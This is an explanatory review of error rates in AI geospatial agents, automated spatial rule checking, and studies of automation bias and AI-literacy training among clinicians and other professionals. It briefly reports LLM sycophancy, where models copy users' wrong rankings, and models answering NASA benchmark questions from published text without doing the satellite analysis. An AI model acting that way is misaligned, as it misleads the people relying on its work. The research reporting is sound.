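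Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)*, tested AI models on 103 environmental tasks in Spain and Portugal and scored them in two ways. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, passed 61.7 per cent of the tasks when it had to satisfy every check. When the score was the fraction of checks passed, the top four models reached 86 to 90 per cent. Other teams had reported similar scores on general GIS tests, so much of the apparent difference in difficulty came from the scoring.

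A lenient definition has the opposite problem. In *GISclaw*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 50 expert-designed tasks, running each task three times. GPT-5.4, working as a single agent, succeeded in every run, but its outputs scored only 0.56 out of 1 for accuracy. Han and colleagues attribute most of the lost marks to strict marking of the maps, which often lacked a legend or used the wrong colours, so the score doesn't mean that nearly half of the analysis was wrong. Still, the same model, which failed none of these tasks, failed 77 per cent of those in GISAgentBench.

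### How the runs go wrong

Pothuri and colleagues sorted the diagnostic notes on 1,381 failed runs by cause, and a run could have more than one. The agent left out a required operation in 28.3 per cent of the runs. In 18.4 per cent it performed the right operations in the wrong order, most often by calculating slope from an elevation grid before changing the grid's resolution. In 13.4 per cent it chose a tool that sounds right but computes something else, such as a plain join where the task needed one that adds up the matches.

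In a further 14.1 per cent, the agent had performed every required operation in a valid order, but the output was still wrong for no visible reason. A reviewer who reads only the list of steps would approve these runs. The fault may lie in the settings of a step, which a list of tool names doesn't show.

Only two of the labels clearly describe a visible failure. In 9.9 per cent of the runs the agent never delivered the file, and in 3.4 per cent it could not recover after a tool failed. Together they cover at most 13.3 per cent. Most of the other runs probably ended with a file that someone could open, although the paper gives no count, and some of those files may have had obvious faults such as a missing column. In one task that all six models failed, Claude-4.6-Opus converted a Dutch land-cover grid to polygons with a single call and submitted the result. No error message appeared, but the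 polygons were in degrees instead of the required metres.

GIS experts had tagged each task in advance with its pitfalls, two of which were associated with more failures. Agents solved 15 per cent of the tasks with invalid or overlapping shapes, compared with about 28 per cent of the rest. They solved 22 per cent of the tasks with mismatched coordinate systems and 28 per cent of those without. Ambiguous boundaries and mixed units did not predict failure. Agents solved 27 to 28 per cent of those tasks, slightly more than their overall average of 24 per cent. The tags overlap, so these differences don't isolate the effect of any one pitfall.

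Sometimes the agent's code is correct but a tool it relies on is faulty. Han and colleagues describe a task that required a vegetation index, calculated from the red and near-infrared bands of a satellite image. The image should have loaded as a stack of grids, one per band, but a helper function returned a single grid. When the agent's code selected position 3 to get a band, it got a row of pixels instead. The calculation still ran without an error message. GPT-5.4 detected that the values were wrong but failed to find the cause in 35 rounds. After the researchers repaired the function, the model finished the task in three rounds.

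In other cases the request omits a figure that a professional would supply. When asked to map the areas that fire stations fail to cover, the models in that study drew circles of 500 to 1,000 metres around each station. The reference used 2,500 metres, based on standards for response times, so the models' uncovered areas were three to five times too large. It is debatable whether the models made a mistake or the client gave incomplete instructions, but either way the map looks finished, and spotting the problem takes someone who knows how far a fire engine is supposed to travel.

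### Automated rule checking

Software can catch some of these errors before a person sees the result. Xiao, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *GeoContra*, wrote a machine-readable contract for each of 7,079 tasks in the Boston area. The contract lists the columns and CRS of the data, the output that the task requires, the operations it needs and the shortcuts it forbids. The system then works as follows:

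1. A checker reads the AI-written program for mistakes, such as measuring a distance before converting the data to a suitable CRS or using a column that doesn't exist.
2. The system runs the program and inspects the output for missing rows, duplicate identifiers, negative distances and shares outside the range from 0 to 1.
3. Another checker confirms that the program used the kind of operation the task calls for, such as a spatial join.
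4. If the program breaks a rule, the system returns it to the model with a list of the violations, and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The researchers ran DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 on all the tasks and 11 open models on 300 of them. The last column of the table is the difference between the first two.

| | Program ran | Ran and broke no rule | Ran but broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
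| DeepSeek-V4 alone | 90.9% | 47.6% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 with GeoContra | 98.2% | 77.5% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 94.7% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with GeoContra | 97.6% | 81.5% | 16.1% |
| 11 open models alone | 33.3% | 18.3% | 15.0% |
| 11 open models with GeoContra | 61.7% | 44.9% | 16.8% |

The two large models rarely wrote programs that crashed, even without help, and more than four-fifths of their failures were programs that ran but broke a rule. Most of the open models' failures were visible. With GeoContra, many more of the open models' programs ran, and the share that ran but broke a rule went up slightly.

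Xiao and colleagues call a program "spatially correct" if it runs and breaks no rule. They don't compare every output with a right answer, so a program can pass and still be wrong. The checker that reads the code looks for suspicious patterns, and may also reject some programs whose results are right. The models that had the repair loop also saw the rules in their first prompt, so the comparison changes two things at once. DeepSeek-V4 on its own produced negative travel times to hospitals in Watertown. With the rules in the prompt, it wrote a clean program at the first attempt, without needing the repair loop. Some of the gain therefore comes from telling the model what the checkers will look for, and the gain in real accuracy could be smaller than the gain shown in the table.

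Rules like these would catch several of the errors in the park example. Checks on row counts and identifiers would reveal that Saint Mary's had dropped out of the table and that another district appeared twice. A rule requiring a projected CRS would prevent a buffer drawn in degrees, but Web Mercator is also a projected CRS and would probably satisfy it. No rule about the program can reveal that the park file is ten years old. Xiao and colleagues note that repairing a program can't fix incomplete source data.

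It is unclear how well safeguards against spatial errors work outside benchmarks. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (2026), a review of the risks of using LLMs in GIS, found hardly any methods that compare an AI system's statement about a place with the map layer it describes. The review also found no field tests of two proposed safeguards: making the model call a GIS function before it states a spatial fact, and making it refuse to answer when the data are insufficient.

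### How far the figures carry over

Changing the tools an analyst connects to a model can affect the error rate more than changing the model. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) tested Google's agent on open-ended problems from practitioners. An AI grader compared each response with a workflow that three independent experts had contributed to. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 3 out of 100 with basic tools, 52 with Google's geospatial tools and 63 when it also had to plan its work first. On simpler questions with fixed answers, the full agent scored 86, while the best basic set-up scored 41. The scores are not success rates, and Google's researchers built both the agent and the two benchmarks.

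Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored higher on both tests than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the older model that came first in GISAgentBench, so the 32.7 per cent is out of date as a measure of what the best systems can do. It is also not very precise, because each model attempted each task only once. With 349 tasks, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, too large to separate the top two models. Scores can also vary widely between attempts. In three identical runs of a task to map mineral deposits, Han and colleagues saw DeepSeek-V3.2 score 1, 3 and 5 out of 5.

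Newer models still make plausible errors. Claude Fable 5, a newer model that the researchers kept out of the test, wrote the reference solutions for GISAgentBench and checked the results with its own code. Three GIS experts then traced the solutions by hand and found areas measured in degrees, slopes calculated from unprojected elevation data and rows matched one place off. All of these solutions had run without an error and produced believable outputs. The paper doesn't give the number of faulty solutions, and the experts may have missed some. In 13.8 per cent of the failed runs, every model failed the task in the same way, which Pothuri and colleagues take as a sign of a problem with the task.

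An agent can give the right answer without doing the analysis. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions drawn from NASA articles, Slonim and colleagues found that models scored above 85 without access to satellite data, because they could answer from the published text. The same models might do much worse on a local question that nobody has written about.

### What rarer errors do to the checker's job

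As tools and models improve, the reviewer sees fewer wrong outputs. Suppose she performs like the reviewer who took course B in the earlier example, flagging 70 per cent of wrong outputs and 10 per cent of right ones. The table shows her results for 1,000 outputs at each of three error rates. The first two are close to DeepSeek-V4's failure rates without and with GeoContra, and the third is hypothetical.

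| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 50 | 88% |
| 200 | 140 | 60 | 80 | 64% |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 98 | 13% |

At the lowest error rate, far fewer errors get past her, so the city is better off, but her work is less rewarding. The share of flags that are right falls from seven in eight at the highest error rate to one in eight. If each review takes 15 minutes, she used to find an error every 43 minutes and now finds one every 18 hours. A manager could easily conclude that the reviews are a waste of time, even though 20 errors would get through without them, instead of six.

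The table also assumes that she remains equally good at spotting errors, which is optimistic. Automated checks remove errors that a rule can describe, such as negative travel times, and she would have noticed many of those herself. The remaining errors, such as an outdated file or the wrong distance for a fire engine, are harder to spot.

Long runs of good results also become common as error rates fall. The chance of getting 20 correct outputs in a row is about one in a million when half of the outputs are wrong, about 1 per cent when a fifth are wrong, and 67 per cent when one in 50 is wrong. An analyst who stops opening the layers after 20 good maps in a row would probably stop after the first 20 maps from the best of these systems, but would almost never stop with the worst.

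## How professionals respond to wrong automated advice

An analyst who stops opening the layers after 20 good maps will eventually receive a bad one. The best evidence on what trained people do when that happens comes from medicine, where researchers have knowingly given clinicians wrong advice and recorded their decisions. The clinicians had ordinary professional training but no special teaching about AI errors, so their results are a baseline for judging any course.

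### Radiologists reading mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, a practice set, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The group sizes in the table come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

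| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right. On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists got two or three right on average, and the very experienced ones got five or six. Across all 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62 per cent, less than the 70 per cent they would have got by copying every suggestion. They were also more likely than the other groups to follow suggestions that overstated how worrying a mammogram was.

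The very experienced group had only five members, so its 45.5 per cent could easily be off by ten points. But that figure is about four standard errors higher than the inexperienced group's, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups.

The harm done by the wrong suggestions is harder to measure. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reported. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The researchers had also planted the errors, at a high rate of 30 per cent. Such frequent errors give radiologists more chances to become suspicious than a good system would, but radiologists may also take less care when no patient depends on the answer.

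Even if wrong advice has a large effect on radiologists, AI doesn't necessarily make them worse overall. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) says the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and contrasts it with randomised trials in which AI helped. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent. Following a system that is usually right usually helps, even for someone who would not notice its errors.

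### Deciding before seeing the advice

Physicians in a simulated intensive care ward were much better at rejecting bad advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 of them using a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's doses and could change their own. The researchers had made up the AI's advice, which was dangerous for two of the six patients.

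The physicians said they would stop 83 per cent of the AI's unsafe dose recommendations, and 29 per cent of the safe ones, from going to the patient automatically. Treating these figures as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d' of about 1.5. The physicians could therefore distinguish unsafe recommendations from safe ones to some extent, but they would still have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe ones through.

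The figure in the paper's abstract is higher, at 92 per cent, because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. This is a generous count, since physicians also asked for a second opinion in 36 per cent of the safe cases, and in 40 per cent of cases before they had seen any advice.

The errors in the experiment were easier to catch because the unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the physicians knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "unsafe" may have inflated the stopping rate.

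Physicians who rejected an unsafe dose recommended by the AI may still have prescribed something closer to it than they had first planned. The researchers calculated how far each physician moved from their first dose towards the AI's dose, as a share of the gap between the two. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

The radiography study used a real AI system that had performed well in the laboratory but poorly on images from a hospital. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each participant received three of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm or hand and judged whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its verdict and percentage confidence. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations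 and gave one of its wrong verdicts with 99.3 per cent confidence.

When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0 per cent to 49.4, and the radiographers' from 68.6 to 64.3. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13 points among students and 15 among radiographers. Because everyone answered before seeing any advice, these changes measure the AI's influence more directly than the gap in the mammography experiment does, and they are far smaller. They are also imprecise. Only 92 of the final decisions were about examinations that the AI got wrong, and two in five participants looked at the X-rays on a mobile phone.

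In both studies, participants gave an answer before they saw the advice. This may be why they resisted wrong advice better than the radiologists reading mammograms did, but the tasks, errors and participants also differed. Neither study included a group that saw the advice from the start.

### Whether expertise protects

In intensive care, physicians with at least five years' experience were not significantly better than their juniors at stopping unsafe advice. The juniors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the experienced physicians, which may have made up for their inexperience. In the radiography study, students changed their minds after about a third of the AI's verdicts and radiographers after about a fifth. That difference was statistically significant, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

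Expertise made a much bigger difference in a recent experiment with 20 radiology residents. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to write 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, which two radiologists checked. Each case had one version with a sensible AI estimate of cancer risk and another with a misleading one, typically about 40 percentage points away. Every resident saw one version of each case and chose what to do next, such as ordering a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

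The ten residents in their first three years chose correctly in 77.3 per cent of cases with a sensible estimate but only 45.3 per cent with a misleading one. When the case described a cancer, the figures were 92 and 48 per cent. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 90.7 per cent with sensible estimates and 89.3 per cent with misleading ones. They did better with both kinds of estimate, so general distrust of AI can't explain their results. But the cases were written descriptions without images, and the residents answered an online form unsupervised. The study also didn't test residents without AI estimates, so some of the early-stage residents' errors may have come from difficulty with the cases themselves.

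A larger study of wound care also suggests that specialist knowledge helps. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), Kücking, Hübner and colleagues analysed answers from 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany. The participants judged from photographs whether the skin at the edge of a chronic wound was macerated (softened by moisture). They assessed six images without AI and six with AI recommendations, half of which were wrong. Nobody had told them that the recommendations could be wrong.

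Participants without certified wound-care training agreed with 46 per cent of the wrong recommendations, while those with it agreed with 29 per cent. After adjusting for profession, age, gender, opinion of the system and accuracy on the unaided images, the difference was 12.5 percentage points. The training may not have caused this difference, because participants had chosen whether to take it. People who seek out a certificate may already be more interested in wounds or more willing to trust their own judgement. The analysis covered only the wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether certified staff also rejected more of the right ones.

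An experiment outside medicine shows why that omission matters. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people recruited online. After a short lesson on effective praise, both groups judged whether a tutor's comment to a student met the standard. The AI's advice was right 80 per cent of the time, and some versions included highlighted text or written reasons. The table averages results across the four versions with advice. The last two rows, calculated from those averages, count rejecting wrong advice as a hit and rejecting right advice as a false alarm.

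| | Tutors | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 30% | 20% |
| Rejected right advice | 18% | 11% |
| d' | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| c | 0.71 | 1.03 |

The tutors caught more of the AI's errors than the lay participants did, but they also rejected more of its good advice. The two groups were almost equally good at telling good advice from bad, and the tutors just disagreed more readily. Because the AI was usually right, this made the tutors' overall score worse.

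Calling these tutors experts may be misleading. They were 22 years old on average, and without AI they did no better than the lay participants. Without advice, both groups misjudged 52 to 54 per cent of the items on which the AI was wrong. With wrong advice, this rose to 70 per cent among tutors and 80 per cent among lay participants. Many apparent cases of following the AI were therefore mistakes people would have made anyway.

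Together, the studies suggest that the most useful expertise is being able to do the particular task without help. The advanced residents had this ability, but the tutors did not. Job titles and years of service are only rough guides to it, and even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice.

### Why wrong advice gets through

One explanation is that people search less once the system has given an answer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. When that happened, the median share of cancers readers caught fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and readers looked at the cases less often and more briefly. The eye movements suggest that these omission errors began with a less thorough search.

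Reduced search doesn't explain what happened in intensive care, where the physicians had already examined the patient. The 19 of 38 physicians for whom eye-tracking worked looked at the AI's screen 37 per cent more often when its advice was unsafe, so something had evidently caught their attention. But they did not look more at the AI's explanations, the chart, the monitor or the patient. They may have remembered enough to reject the advice without checking again. If they didn't, they gave their extra attention to the suspicious output instead of the evidence that could have shown whether it was wrong.

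Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, could explain why physicians moved towards doses that they would not allow. Sánchez suggests that when clinicians' reliance on AI is poorly calibrated, its output anchors their judgement and they settle any disagreement by deferring to it. He presents this as a framework that nobody has yet tested directly. People's own first answers can also anchor them. Rainey and colleagues suggest that lower trust may lead qualified radiographers to stick with their initial decisions, which would help only when those decisions were right.

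People may also defer because checking takes effort. Kücking and colleagues cite an earlier review reporting that automation bias occurs even in simple tasks if the advice is hard to verify. In the tutoring experiment, adding written reasons raised the time per item from about 6 seconds to about 11, yet participants followed more of the wrong advice. They apparently spent at least some of the extra time reading the AI's argument, which did not replace an independent check.

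The most troubling possibility is that people see the contrary evidence and don't use it. The residents in the breast-imaging experiment gave each case a BI-RADS category and chose what to do next. With misleading estimates, they still chose the correct category 93 times, but in about 18 of those cases they chose the action that matched the AI's wrong estimate. The early-stage residents also reported less confidence in the misleading estimates than in the sensible ones, so they had some sense that something was wrong. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues interpret this as delegating responsibility to the AI, though they recorded the residents' answers but not their reasons.

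All of these causes can lead to the same wrong answer, but they need different remedies. A checklist might help someone who never looked at the evidence, but it would do little for a junior professional who saw the problem and didn't feel entitled to overrule the system.

### What accident reports add

Experiments usually test one person doing a single task in a quiet room. Accident reports show how an employer's rules and the pressure of events affect whether people follow automated advice. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can track aircraft and missiles, identify them and fire without human input, but the Army and Navy taught their crews to use them very differently.

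Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, and training emphasised rote drills over judgement. The system also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of these incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to approve the engagement, and someone did. Approving a wrong engagement is a commission error, but the operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system, so blaming only their individual judgement would be misleading.

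The Navy gave people a larger role. It had several sailors help identify each aircraft and warned in a training manual that the identification equipment might malfunction. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes nevertheless shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack. The fatal error was failing to use correct information from the system, so training people to be sceptical of automation does not guarantee good decisions under stress.

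Aviation cases show that an interface can lead even highly trained people to make mistakes. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall despite an alarm, because many other alerts distracted them. Boeing added flight-control software to the 737 MAX without explaining it adequately to pilots. After two crashes that killed 346 people, investigators found that the pilots had not responded to the software as Boeing had assumed they would.

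The British Post Office scandal, which Kahn and colleagues also describe, is closer to office work. A faulty accounting system, which was not an AI, showed shortfalls at local branches, and 736 people who ran them were wrongly prosecuted. Accepting the system's figures meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. Asking how likely that was would have been a domain check.

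These cases can't show how much training matters. The Army and the Navy differed in training, doctrine, staffing and mission, so nobody can tell which difference led to which accident. Nobody has counted how often operators corrected the system, so the reports can't show whether better-trained crews fail less often.

### What this means for people who check maps

The percentages from these studies shouldn't be applied to map-making. A radiologist can see the image the AI analysed, whereas a planner may receive a finished map without the files behind it. To check it, she has to request the layers, open them and perhaps rerun a step. If people defer more when checking takes more effort, she may be more likely than the radiologist to accept a wrong result. However, a second look at a mammogram may only produce another opinion, whereas many spatial errors have a definite test. For example, a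 geodesic measurement shows whether a buffer reaches 400 metres.

The findings on expertise probably carry over, but separately for each kind of knowledge an analysis requires. A planner with ten years in the city may know nothing about coordinate systems, while a GIS specialist from elsewhere may know nothing about the city. Either could catch one kind of error and miss another, so an office that relies on "an experienced reviewer" should find out which parts of the analysis that person can do unaided.

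The analyst could easily try deciding first. Before opening the agent's table, she could write down a rough share for two or three districts she knows well. She could then compare the AI's figures with estimates it had not influenced, though this would not help with districts she doesn't know. The intensive care and radiography results make this a reasonable precaution, but they do not establish that it works, even for clinicians.

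## Teaching general AI literacy and warning users about errors

The cheapest way to help professionals resist wrong AI advice would be to tell them that AI makes errors, either in a course on how AI works and where it fails or in an on-screen message. An employer can use the same course or message for every profession, and European law now calls for employers to do something similar. It is much less certain that people catch more AI errors when they know AI makes them.

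### Trained physicians with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. For each case they could use conventional reference material and an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases for 22 physicians, chosen at random, and left all the recommendations unaltered for the other 22.

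Three physicians then marked each answer without knowing which group it came from. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

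The adjusted gaps come from a statistical model, so they differ from simple subtraction, which gives 11.6 points for the reasoning score. That figure is an average over six cases, three of which had no errors. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 23 points lower on the others. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, their scores on the faulty cases fell by about 33 points.

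The trial shows that physicians can still be misled after finishing a 20-hour AI course. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial does not measure its effect. The trial was designed instead to study the extent and patterns of automation bias, according to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025).

Measuring the effect of the course would require two more groups of untrained physicians, one given error-free advice and one given advice with the same errors. If the untrained physicians lost 28 points to the errors, the course would have halved the damage. If they lost 14, as the trained physicians did, it would have made no difference. If they lost only 7, the course would have doubled the damage, perhaps because learning to use a tool well also makes people trust it more. The published result is compatible with all three.

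The trial also does not show that better teaching would fail. The course spent only part of its 20 hours on evaluating output, and physicians who sign up for an AI course may be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source impairs reasoning. The physicians might have done just as badly if the errors had come from a colleague's note or a textbook, in which case "automation bias" would be a misleading name for the result. The trial did not test this, because no group received the same faulty text under a colleague's name.

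The objection doesn't make a wrong diagnosis any less harmful to the patient, but it matters for course design. Teaching people about AI makes sense if they believe it more readily than they believe a colleague, but if both mislead them equally easily, they need practice in checking any second opinion, and a lecture on how LLMs work may not help.

The same group's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested the benefits of AI advice. It ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 60 physicians whose AI training had included teaching on LLMs. All could use conventional resources, and some could also use an LLM. Among the 58 who finished, those with the LLM scored 71.4 per cent and those without it scored 42.6 per cent. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

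The researchers concluded that the result highlights a critical need for AI education. But everyone in this trial had received the training too, so the 27.5 points measure how much access to an LLM helped trained physicians. An untrained group with the same access might have gained as much or much less.

The LLM working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians must have rejected some of its good advice or failed to obtain it, perhaps by asking less complete questions than the researchers did. In the later trial, physicians with similar training accepted bad advice. Although the two trials are not directly comparable, the results suggest that trained physicians still relied on the LLM too little in some cases and too much in others. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of accuracy signals,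 also recruited only AI-trained physicians, so it too lacks an untrained group for comparison.

### Courses for students and consultants

Medical schools have begun to combine such teaching with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise for second-year medical students who had not yet started clinical training. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot and rated how much it had influenced them.

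Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the AI, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. They could tell that the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made them more or less accurate.

The lecture may have helped, but the exercise can't show whether it did, because it compared students' answers before and after they used the AI, and they had heard the lecture before giving either answer. The weakest students gained the most from the chatbot, but they also had the most room to improve, and some may have been unlucky on their first attempt. Hayden and colleagues recommend following the case with a teacher-led discussion, which would at least let the 26 students find out what had gone wrong.

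Some courses teach people to get better answers from an AI rather than to judge its answers. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested teaching on AI literacy and prompting in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, a study of LLMs' tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. People's mistakes carried over into the AI's replies, which made the advice worse and lowered the final scores. The teaching significantly improved the advice, because the AI copied people's incorrect rankings less directly, but it did not stop their errors from spreading.

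An analyst who tells an agent that the northern districts are short of parks could cause the same problem. If she writes down her own estimates before opening the agent's table, so that the table doesn't sway her, she should keep them out of the prompt. Otherwise the agent may only be repeating what she told it when it agrees with her.

Studies of school-age learners seem to disagree about the effects of short courses. According to its full title, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI-literacy intervention improved students' regulation of their LLM use in a science task. According to the title of a 2025 preprint in its reference list, a short-term intervention "does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations". Both could be right, since someone can use an LLM more thoughtfully and still believe its wrong answers.

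In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group tasks that were either within or beyond the abilities of the AI of the time. Some consultants were also trained in prompt engineering, or how to phrase requests to an AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to plausible but false AI output, cites the experiment as evidence that even experts may struggle to identify where AI is likely to perform poorly. Skill in prompting may not help them do this, because an excellent prompt for a task that the AI can't do will probably still make the reply look better.

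### Warnings on the screen

A warning takes seconds to read, and researchers can easily withhold it from a comparison group. The experiments on warnings can therefore measure the effect of the information itself, which the physician trials could not.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments with an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples with dark and light cells and judged whether each sample was positive. Some learned that samples with mostly dark cells were positive, others that samples with mostly light cells were. Before the main task, everyone had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly.

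They then judged 60 samples with the AI's verdict shown above each picture, followed by 25 without the AI. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60. All ten had the same mix of colours, such as 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light. The AI was right about the other 50, including samples with the reverse mix, which were just as close to an even split.

One experiment gave university students the AI's approximate error rate, worded in two ways. The other two gave adults recruited online a general warning that AI systems can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. In the last experiment, another group read the warning but worked without the AI throughout. The table shows the average share of samples that each group misclassified.

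| Experiment and group | People | AI wrong | Reverse mix, AI right | Same mix as "AI wrong", after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error rate:** told 20% of advice is wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Told 80% of advice is correct | 52 | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Told nothing | 59 | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| **General warning:** warned | 100 | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Not warned | 98 | 30% | 6% | 28% |
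| **Repeat with extra group:** warned | 81 | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| Not warned | 84 | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| Warned, worked without AI | 78 | 4% | 13% | 6% |

The students who read that 20 per cent of the advice was wrong made fewer than half as many errors on the misleading samples as those who read nothing. The difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, as the uninformed students came to follow the AI more. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. It did in their data, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant and could be due to chance.

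Something other than knowing the AI's error rate protected people from its wrong advice. The students who had been told nothing followed that advice most often, yet they estimated the error rate most accurately when asked afterwards. Their average estimate was 22 per cent, and the true figure was 17 per cent.

The general warning cut errors on the misleading samples from 30 to 17 per cent in one experiment. When the researchers repeated it, errors fell only from 35 to 32 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Roughly pooling the two results gives a reduction of about 9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 16. A warning probably reduces errors, but the effect could be very small.

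People working without the AI misclassified only 4 per cent of the samples that misled the others. Over all 60 samples, they got about 3 per cent wrong, while the warned AI users got about 6 per cent wrong. The AI's correct verdicts helped on the reverse mix, where the unassisted group made more mistakes, but not enough to make up for the harm done by its wrong ones.

The experiment shows that people who are able to spot an error, and have read a warning that errors occur, can still follow the AI. It doesn't show that people are generally better off without AI, because participants could classify about 97 per cent of the samples correctly on their own, while the AI classified only 83 per cent correctly. An office would normally adopt a system because it is faster or more accurate than its staff.

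The warned group also made fewer errors than the unwarned group after the AI was switched off, 15 per cent against 24. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that a warning stops people from absorbing the AI's bias. In the repeat experiment, the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, and that is the comparison that matters most. The earlier experiment with the general warning supports the claim better.

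Where the warnings helped, they did more than raise general suspicion, since warned participants made few extra mistakes when the AI was right. This is probably because the AI's answers were easy to check. Everyone had just shown that they could tell mostly dark samples from mostly light ones, and checking took one look at a picture already on the screen, so the warning only had to remind them to look.

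To check finished maps, an analyst has to open the layers and spend several minutes on each map, often with a deadline approaching. None of the three experiments tested whether a warning would still work under those conditions, and their participants began the task within minutes of reading the warning.

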